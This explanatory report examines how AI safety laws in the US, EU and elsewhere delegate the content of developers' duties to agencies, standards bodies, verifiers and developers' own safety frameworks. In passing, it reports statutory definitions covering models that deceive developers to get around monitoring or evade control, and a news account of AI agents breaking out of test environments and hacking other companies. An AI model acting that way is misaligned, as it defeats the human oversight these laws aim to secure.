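# Broad delegation in AI laws and its effects on safety compliance

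## What does it mean for an AI law to delegate?

A legislature delegates when it gives someone else the power to decide what a law requires. Legislatures have long done this. A statute forbids unfair competition or unsafe food in a sentence, and officials, courts and companies spend decades deciding what counts as "unfair" or "unsafe". AI lawmakers have done the same. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), adopted in 2025, both impose safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both laws leave part of the content of those duties to be decided later.

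A specified obligation is a duty that the statute spells out, such as registering by 1 March or keeping records for five years. An open-ended duty names a goal or a quality, such as "reasonable" precautions or "adequate" testing, and somebody decides later what it requires. Legislators often choose open-ended duties for AI safety, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the dangers that worry them. People disagree about whether this makes AI safer.

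### Who writes what, and whom it binds

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as an Act of Congress, an Act of Parliament, or a California bill once the governor signs it. It binds everyone it covers, and courts apply it. The EU calls its directly applicable statutes "Regulations", so the AI Act is legislation even though it is called a Regulation.

A regulation in the ordinary sense is a rule with the force of law that an executive body makes under a statute. To make one, a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider and answer significant public comments, and issue the final text with a statement of its basis and purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court described these steps in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015).

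Guidance is an authority's published reading of the law. It does not bind the courts, and agencies can issue it quickly because they can skip the comment procedure. They can also withdraw it quickly, as in the *Perez* dispute. The US Labor Department wrote in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not fall under an exemption from overtime pay. In 2006, after the underlying regulation was rewritten, it wrote that they did. In 2010 it withdrew that letter and returned to its earlier view without notice or a chance to comment. The lenders' trade association sued and lost in the Supreme Court, which reasoned that an agency that can issue guidance without the comment procedure can also reverse it that way. The Court added that Congress can write a safe harbour into the statute to protect firms that relied on an earlier reading.

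A technical standard is a document from a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that sets out how to meet a requirement. Standards are voluntary, but European law gives some of them legal effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies to draft a harmonised standard, reviews the result, and may then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this means public authorities must prove that the firm does not comply.

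*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might regulate frontier developers, notes that regulations tend to add specifics to statutes, and technical standards tend to add specifics to regulations. Highly detailed legislation and highly abstract technical standards are both rare.

### Precision and delegation

Critics who call an AI law vague may mean that the text does not settle what a developer must do, or that the wrong people will end up settling it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) is about treaties, but its terms apply well to AI laws. It uses "precision" for how unambiguously rules define the conduct they require, and "delegation" for how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, and perhaps to make further ones.

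"The Concept of Legalization" treats a law's precision and its delegation of authority as independent. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" with little further detail, but strong courts and agencies have developed increasingly precise precedent under it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is precise and elaborate but delegates almost no authority. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer had general language and no strong institution to fill in the details.

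Precision and delegation are only partly independent. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later article, points out that high precision can indicate low delegation. A text that settles everything leaves nothing to delegate. Imprecision leaves room for delegation but does not determine who receives the power.

That last point matters for AI because laws that look equally loose can differ in who fills the gap. A legislature can write a vague duty and name nobody to clarify it, which leaves the courts to do so, usually after harm has occurred. It can instead order an agency to clarify the duty through precise regulations by a fixed date. Or it can specify procedure but not substance, by requiring a firm to publish and follow a safety plan while letting the firm decide what goes in it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named this last technique and traced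 it through US food safety, where meat and poultry plants must identify hazards, choose control points and set their own limits for each.

Precision is also different from strictness. In an example that Abbott and colleagues borrow, motorists normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten below that. They will drive more slowly under a sign reading "drive slowly" than under a limit of 55.

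Legal scholars call precise duties "rules" and open-ended ones "standards". A speed limit is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. In AI law, however, a standard is also a technical document from ISO or its European counterparts, often the most detailed text in the whole system. "The Act relies on standards" could therefore mean that the Act is vague or that engineers are writing several hundred pages of technical detail to go with it. To avoid confusion, this report uses "open-ended duty" for the legal sense, and "standard" below means only the technical document.

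Even lawyers use the terms "rule" and "standard" inconsistently, as the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow complained. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) proposed to distinguish them by when the law gets its content. A rule gets its content before people act, for example through a list of hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances", and a court decides afterwards which ones those were. Kaplow treated this as separate from how finely the law distinguishes one case from another, since a jury asked an open question may weigh far fewer factors than a tax code does. He also argued that a law's wording is a poor guide to whether it is a rule or a standard. If everyone expects the judge to rely on a recent government study of toxicity, people know in advance nearly as much as a published list would have told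 them. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) had already built a theory of costs on this difference in timing, which the discussion of unclear duties returns to later.

### One duty written five ways

An AI law might require developers to assess catastrophic risk before releasing a model. In California's law, catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control or giving expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. Five imaginary clauses could each impose this duty.

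| Who supplies the content | Clause |
|---|---|
| The statute | "Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer shall run the six tests in Schedule A and file the scores thirty days ahead." |
| An agency | "Before release, the developer shall assess catastrophic risk as the agency prescribes. The agency shall issue regulations within eighteen months." |
| A standards body | "Before release, the developer shall assess catastrophic risk. Authorities shall presume compliance where the developer follows a recognised technical standard." |
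| The developer | "The developer shall write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk before release." |
| The courts | "The developer shall take reasonable care to assess catastrophic risk before release." |

Now imagine a compliance officer, the employee whose job is to keep the company within the law, on the morning each clause takes effect.

If the statute contains the full schedule, the officer knows nearly everything the law requires. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a compute threshold, and engineers can estimate before training starts whether a model will exceed it. The schedule also lists the six tests, but the officer cannot know whether they will still measure anything useful in two years. Only the legislature can replace them, and a bill to amend the schedule faces the same committees, votes and possible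 veto as the original. Schuett and colleagues doubted in 2024 that anyone could write such a schedule well. Evaluators have to elicit abilities that a model does not show by default, and the best way to do so differs between models, which gives a developer's own staff an advantage over any drafter. They describe three increasingly specific versions of the same requirement: "adequate" methods for testing the system, a named set of methods with the kinds of ability to test for, and a complete testing regime. For now, Schuett and colleagues favour staying near the abstract end.

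Under the agency clause, the officer knows that a duty exists and when the details should arrive. Until then, there may be nothing to comply with unless the drafters supplied a stopgap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, told the Commerce Department to define which models had to report, and it set 10²⁶ operations as the test in the meantime. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold from 2027 and kept the original figure if the agency did nothing. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which compares these texts, argues that agencies can update definitions far more easily than legislators can amend statutes, and usually with more expertise. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating a new agency could take years and that rulemaking will lag behind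 improvements in algorithms. The agency could issue guidance sooner, on the same terms that applied to the mortgage lenders.

The standards clause leaves the officer dependent on a committee. If a recognised technical standard exists, the company can follow it and be confident that it complies. If not, the company has only the duty itself, with no detail on how to meet it. Similarly, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but that sentence lists no protocols. European experience suggests that standards take a long time to arrive. The joint committee drafting AI standards dates from June 2021, and the Commission expected the first harmonised ones in 2026, with its own review still to follow. Those standards cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems,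 a separate category, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. They do not cover general-purpose models. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on drafts that pass their public enquiry and to hold any comments for the next edition, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee's members control the text, though the Commission can withhold the citation that gives it legal effect.

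The officer whose company writes its own safety framework, a published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, starts with the most knowledge of it and may have drafted it. Changing it takes a management decision. SB 53 works largely this way. Large frontier developers must write, implement and publish a framework, according to CalMatters, which tracks California bills, and must update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that the topics the framework must address include how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

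The company's freedom is also the weakness of this clause. Abbott and colleagues observe that when nobody else has authority to interpret a general norm, the actors it governs interpret it themselves, and may do so to suit their interests. An authority with power to judge the plan can reduce that danger, but the officer is then less certain. US meat plants can use their safety plans without prior approval, but inspectors can later find a plan inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer consider this ambiguity over what counts as good management a persistent difficulty of the method.

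A duty of "reasonable care" gives the officer the least guidance. A lawyer can describe how courts have treated other dangerous products, and the company can copy what careful competitors do. But no court will rule on whether the company's assessment was good enough until someone suffers harm and sues, long after the release. Judges can revise the duty, but only when a case reaches them. As Kaplow's point about the toxicity study suggests, the officer would have more to work from if courts came to treat a respected technical standard as the measure of care. California's legislature used similar words in SB 53 without making them a rule. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

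An independent verifier is a private body that a government approves to assess a developer's safety practices. Verifiers could be a fifth way to fill gaps in the law, alongside agencies, standards bodies, developers and courts, and they can be combined with any of the clauses. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, licensed verifiers would assess large developers every six months. A verifier that checks a company against detailed text written by someone else adds enforcement but little content. If no such text exists, the verifier's own checklist determines in practice what the developer must do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that many current US bills acknowledge the lack of standards for AI tools or for verifiers, and rely on existing guidance.

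Real statutes mix these techniques. Schuett and colleagues therefore assess the precision of each requirement separately and consider it an oversimplification to call a whole regime specific or vague. For example, they would keep capability testing requirements abstract but make reporting duties quite detailed, because governments already know roughly what information they want.

### Two answers, and what would support them

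Open-ended duties might help safety law keep up with AI, or they might make developers plan and comply worse. Schuett and colleagues argue for the first view, with qualifications. They recommend starting with high-level duties, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, urgently building regulators' expertise, and moving towards detailed rules over time. Their case rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Regulatory uncertainty is a firm's inability to predict what the law will require, when, or how officials will enforce it. Schuett and colleagues write that anyone who rejects the assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

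Defenders of the second answer reject the last assumption in particular. A firm that cannot tell what the law requires may put off investment or spend its safety budget on whatever looks defensible. It may overcomply for fear of falling short, or misjudge the requirement and do too little. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts both errors when a law's scope is unclear, along with more litigation and less protection for the public.

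Evidence that delegation helps laws adapt would include statutory thresholds or tests that stopped catching dangerous models soon after enactment, and agencies or standards bodies that revised their texts in time to matter. Better evidence would be developers adopting stronger assessments under an open-ended duty than a fixed list would have required. Evidence against broad delegation would include duties that took effect before anyone had specified what they required, companies that read the same words very differently, and safety frameworks that grew weaker when competition increased. A rise in investment or compliance after an authority clarified a duty would be especially strong evidence, because the firms and the goal stay the same while the uncertainty falls.

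Companies' complaints about vague laws are weak evidence of harm, because companies have reasons to complain whether or not vagueness harms them. A long safety framework is also weak evidence that a law is working, since it may describe work the developer would have done anyway. Poor compliance with an open-ended duty proves little unless we know how the same firms behave under specific obligations, which they can also game. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a stark example of a company exploiting detailed rules.

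## How much do American AI laws and bills spell out?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Under all three laws, developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine a large developer that violates its framework. The laws specify exactly which developers they cover, when reports are due and how high the fines go, but they set no level of safety that a model must reach. A bill in Congress would set one but leave federal officials and private verifiers to work out what it means in practice.

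### Three state laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a version that the New York State Senate (2026) took up in January 2026 to replace the original text. The Illinois governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in early July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties do not apply until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

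The three state laws cover the same developers and define catastrophic risk the same way. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

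| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
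| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Left to the developer's framework | Risk thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, use of outside assessors, security | The same, described "in detail" | The same as California |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
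| Agency power to make regulations | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | To implement the Act "as needed", and to consider further reporting or publication duties | None stated |

Even the rows that look exact depend on someone's judgement. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This makes the deadline earlier than if it ran from discovery, as California's does, but the developer has to decide when its suspicion has become reasonable. California's rule is simpler, but it gives a developer that investigates slowly more time.

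The list of incidents is precise but narrow. In all three states, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, September 2026) refers to several recent cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under these definitions, a developer would probably have no duty to report such a breakout if nobody was hurt, unless the model had deceived the developer in the way described, whereas a vaguer definition might have covered it.

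Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three statutes cover only large frontier developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What the safety framework leaves open

Each state requires the framework to cover the same ten topics, in nearly identical wording. A developer must describe how it uses national and international technical standards, how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. It must also describe how it reviews those safeguards before release, whether and how outsiders check its work, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The remaining topics are incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from the developer's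 own use of its models.

The statutes set no values for any of the ten topics. A developer could set its threshold for biological danger so high that no current model would reach it and still, on the face of the text, meet the requirement to define one. But a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same fines as one that publishes nothing, so its voluntary promises become legally binding once it writes them into the framework.

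This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A violation is easier to spot if a company promises a particular test, with a particular pass mark, before every release than if it promises to "evaluate models appropriately." Having to publish the framework works against this incentive, because customers and rivals can compare frameworks and the laws forbid materially false statements about compliance. But a developer can loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

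New York's wording is slightly tighter. Its developers must describe "in detail how" they "handle" the ten topics, while California and Illinois require a description of how a developer "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the framework duties in New York and California as identical, and companies may well publish one document for both. Still, New York officials could cite the words "in detail" against a three-page framework.

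### Two laws built on reasonable care

In 2024, a year before they passed SB 53, California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 1047 as a broader bill that drew criticism for heavy-handed mandates, and calls SB 53 a strategic shift. SB 53 passed by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly.

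The two bills differ most in how they treat a company that follows a bad plan. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that the plan itself fell short of reasonable care, whereas a company that writes a weak framework and follows it has met its central duty under SB 53. SB 53 therefore gives developers far more certainty about whether they are complying, but it gives the state less power to challenge what their frameworks contain.

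Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also required "reasonable care", in this case to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The duty applied to companies that build and use systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company would be presumed to have used reasonable care, unless somebody showed otherwise, if it completed the paperwork and assessments listed in the act and followed any regulations from the state attorney general. This works much like the European system of harmonised standards, in that the legal wording stays broad but a careful firm has specific steps to follow. In August 2025, before anyone had to comply, a special session of the legislature moved the start date from February to the end of June 2026.

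### Who may fill the gaps

An agency with power to make regulations can settle questions that a law's text leaves open. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the three state laws with a federal draft on this point, ranking Illinois near the bottom, New York in the middle and the federal draft at the top. The statutes support this ranking, with some qualifications.

Bullock finds that the Illinois statute grants no explicit power to make regulations, so the only audit rules are those in the statute itself. Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". Developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble, restrained only by the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after an accident. The statute does bar either side from holding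 a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. It also gives the state emergency management agency minor powers, such as setting the registration form and listing equivalent federal rules on its website, but no power to decide what counts as a competent audit.

Bullock could have gone further, because the Illinois audit is also limited in scope. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and reporting duties, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor need not judge whether the framework is any good, so even an excellent auditor would mostly be comparing a company's conduct with its own framework. Bullock regards the Illinois provisions as well designed and blames the state's limited capacity to run a technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

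California's statute supports Bullock's claim that officials cannot force a company to publish a fuller framework than the text requires. Bullock's example is the short, general framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may make regulations only to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least equivalent to California's. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. The attorney general could still sue a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", but the case would be hard to win because the duty is only to describe an approach.

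The scope of New York's power is harder to judge. Its regulator may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. Bullock calls it "some rulemaking authority" and, for practical and constitutional reasons, doubts that a state financial regulator could use it as precisely as the US Commerce Department could. The Act's text could support either description. The regulator could probably define the phrase "in detail", or require developers to submit their frameworks, which the Act gives as an example. A rule setting a maximum level of risk would be much harder to justify as implementing the Act, because the Act doesn't set one. A later section covers how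 far a legislature may delegate such powers.

### New York's route to the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The June version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an open-ended duty like the one in SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it would also have required developers to publish a safety and security protocol and give the state attorney general access to the unredacted version. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the June version as too broad.

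Governor Hochul made a similar complaint when she signed the bill in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, her signing memorandum faulted it for "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and brought New York's definitions and framework duties close to California's. They also moved oversight from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, although the attorney general still sues for the fines.

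So the amendments dealt with the vagueness of the main duty by removing that duty. They did little to address the concern that officials would make up the requirements later. If anything, that concern applies more strongly to the amended Act, since the new office can write regulations. A law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that some definitions now match those in California's law, while other provisions differ markedly from it.

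The new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has so far been setting itself up. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The office decides what the registration form must contain, which is itself a small delegation. A week after registration opened, the state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes a new state research centre that will study whether AI systems are secure,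 open to manipulation or capable of dangerous outputs. The centre's findings could eventually give the office better grounds for detailed rules.

Hochul has hinted at more ambitious uses. Spangler reports that the governor said at the September announcement that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down. The newspaper's summary line used the stronger verb "require", but the RAISE Act has no clause that obliges developers to build any particular safeguard. The office could perhaps order developers to report whether they have a shutdown mechanism, but the state would probably need a new statute to make them build one. Hochul may want such a statute. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 24 November that AI regulation would feature in the governor's next annual address.

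The office also has wide discretion over the confidential reports it will receive, and may share them with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials in those states could then see reports required by one state's law, without any legislature voting on the arrangement.

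### The Great American AI Act draft

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Bullock views its approach to safety favourably but criticises its treatment of the states. The draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and make it something close to a regulator. CAISI would have to write rules on licensing independent verifiers, their conflicts of interest and the minimum content of their assessments. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks.

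Bullock considers the words "minimum quality" the main advance over the state laws, because they would let an agency reject a framework that covers every topic but contains nothing useful. The agency would have to be willing to do so. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that the powers would still be worth having if a later official or incident created the will to use them.

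Bullock called the draft's lack of effective whistleblower protections a serious defect and found its enforcement powers unclear. Auditors could examine whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient, and CAISI could penalise a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records. But a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might not have to act on the auditor's advice. CAISI might try to require this by regulation, but Bullock would rather Congress did so in the statute, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

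### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers only frontier models. The bill, still a proposal, would turn several of the draft's permissions into requirements with deadlines.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The regulations would have to go through the usual public comment procedure and address nine topics, which closely follow the states' list. The Under Secretary would then review the regulations at least once a year and update them as necessary. Large developers would have to publish frameworks one year after enactment.

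If the regulations arrived on time, developers would have about six months to adjust. But the 180-day deadline would run from enactment, even if nobody had yet become Under Secretary. If the regulations were late, the framework duty would begin anyway, and developers would have only the bill's nine topics to fall back on. That would leave them roughly where California's developers are today.

The bill has no such fallback for verifiers. Its strictest tier covers "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These companies must hire a licensed verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so slow licensing would postpone the duty.

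To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan naming its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Once licensed, the verifier reports on the developer at least every six months. It loses its licence if its methods become obsolete. It also loses it if models it has verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The licence matters more because the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct.

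The verifier judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. In the simplest reading, this is a comparison of expected values:

probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

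Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and that the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of that accident at one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If a second verifier puts the chance at one in twenty, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The verifiers disagree only about a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. The bill does not specify how to estimate it, whose benefits count, or how to weigh deaths against profits.

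Under the definition, mitigation is acceptable relative to benefit, so a more useful model may carry more risk. A developer could pass by strengthening its safeguards or by persuading the verifier that the model will do more good. Some readers will find this sensible, since societies accept risks from cars and medicines on similar grounds. But it makes the only level of safety in the bill depend on forecasts of commercial and social value, which developers are best placed to make and have an incentive to inflate.

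The Under Secretary could narrow these questions in the minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise, verifiers would settle them in their plans, one company at a time. Congress would then have left the content of the duty to an agency, which would have left it to private firms paid by the regulated companies.

The enforcement gap that Bullock found in the earlier draft is smaller in this bill. A developer must respond within fourteen days to recommended corrective actions, and the verifier must then give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. A violation at any step carries a fine of up to $1 million per day. But the bill does not plainly require developers to achieve acceptable levels or carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create that duty or might concern only the verifiers.

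Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. An order would require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only as one that is "present or impending". The bill is much more specific about procedure, with requirements for written reasons, hearings, deadlines and a named court. It would also make these orders the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. That provision came a month after the Commerce Department had used export controls against one of Anthropic's models.

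### What would happen to the state laws

Either federal text would displace much of what the states have written. For three years, the June draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock would accept Congress replacing only the states' transparency, audit and incident-reporting laws, but thinks the draft goes further and is harmful overall as written.

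The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that trade. It limits preemption to those three subjects and lets states keep generally applicable laws and protections for children, but it has no three-year limit. It would also bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, without making clear what "new" means. SB 53 would survive if the word means new since the federal act, but not if it means additional to the federal duties.

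A December 2025 executive order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Developers planning for 2027 therefore have to prepare for New York's and Illinois's requirements without knowing how long they will last.

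## What happened when the EU, South Korea and Canada left the details for later?

The EU, South Korea and Canada each wrote an AI law that left important details for others to supply later. In the EU, the details came so late that lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems six days before the first of those duties would have applied. South Korea settled its main regulation the same month its law took effect. Canada's bill died before anyone had made the regulations that would have decided which systems it covered.

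### Who fills in the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, and AI that works as a safety component in products covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

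The European Commission can change some parts of the Act by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. It can use this power to add uses to Annex III or change the compute threshold for general-purpose models. The next section covers how far the EU treaties allow this. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act.

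Most of the AI Act's technical detail should come from harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the arrangement in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. Commission officials observe the drafting committee but may not rewrite the standards' technical content. If no adequate standard appears, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications".

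### One duty, from Article 9 to an engineer

For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must run a risk management system throughout the product's life under Article 9, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against those risks and test the software against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but Article 9 gives no measure of acceptability.

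An engineer could carry out most of these steps from the text of the Act. One obvious hazard is that the software has learned from past hiring decisions to rank women lower. In an invented example, the software shortlists 15% of the men and 12% of the women in a test on applicants with similar records. After the engineer retrains it, the women's rate rises to 13.5%, but the software gets slightly worse at predicting who will do the job well. Article 9 doesn't specify whether the engineer can stop there or must narrow the gap further.

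The engineer would look next at the harmonised standard on risk management. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, as summarised in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. But *AI Risk Management*, the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, notes that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk and that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

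The company might require the women's shortlisting rate to be at least 0.9 of the men's. The original software would fail, at 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, and the retrained version would just pass, at 13.5 ÷ 15 = 0.9. A competitor could choose 0.75 and sell the original software without retraining it. Both companies would have an objective criterion and could probably follow the standard if they justified their figures.

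EU lawmakers have then left the decision about what is safe enough to a standards committee, which has left it to the company selling the product. This is reasonable, since no committee could sensibly set one tolerable level of risk for recruitment software, exam marking and medical devices. The standard would still give companies a common sequence of steps and inspectors records to check. But for most Annex III uses the company also assesses its own conformity, so a national authority may be the first outsider to question the 0.75, after the software has gone on sale.

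The Commission could still object, because a standard that lets each company choose its own pass mark fits poorly with its checklist for harmonised standards. The checklist calls for requirements clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and for tests that others can reproduce.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It wanted them by 30 April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, how they fitted together, and what each one covered.

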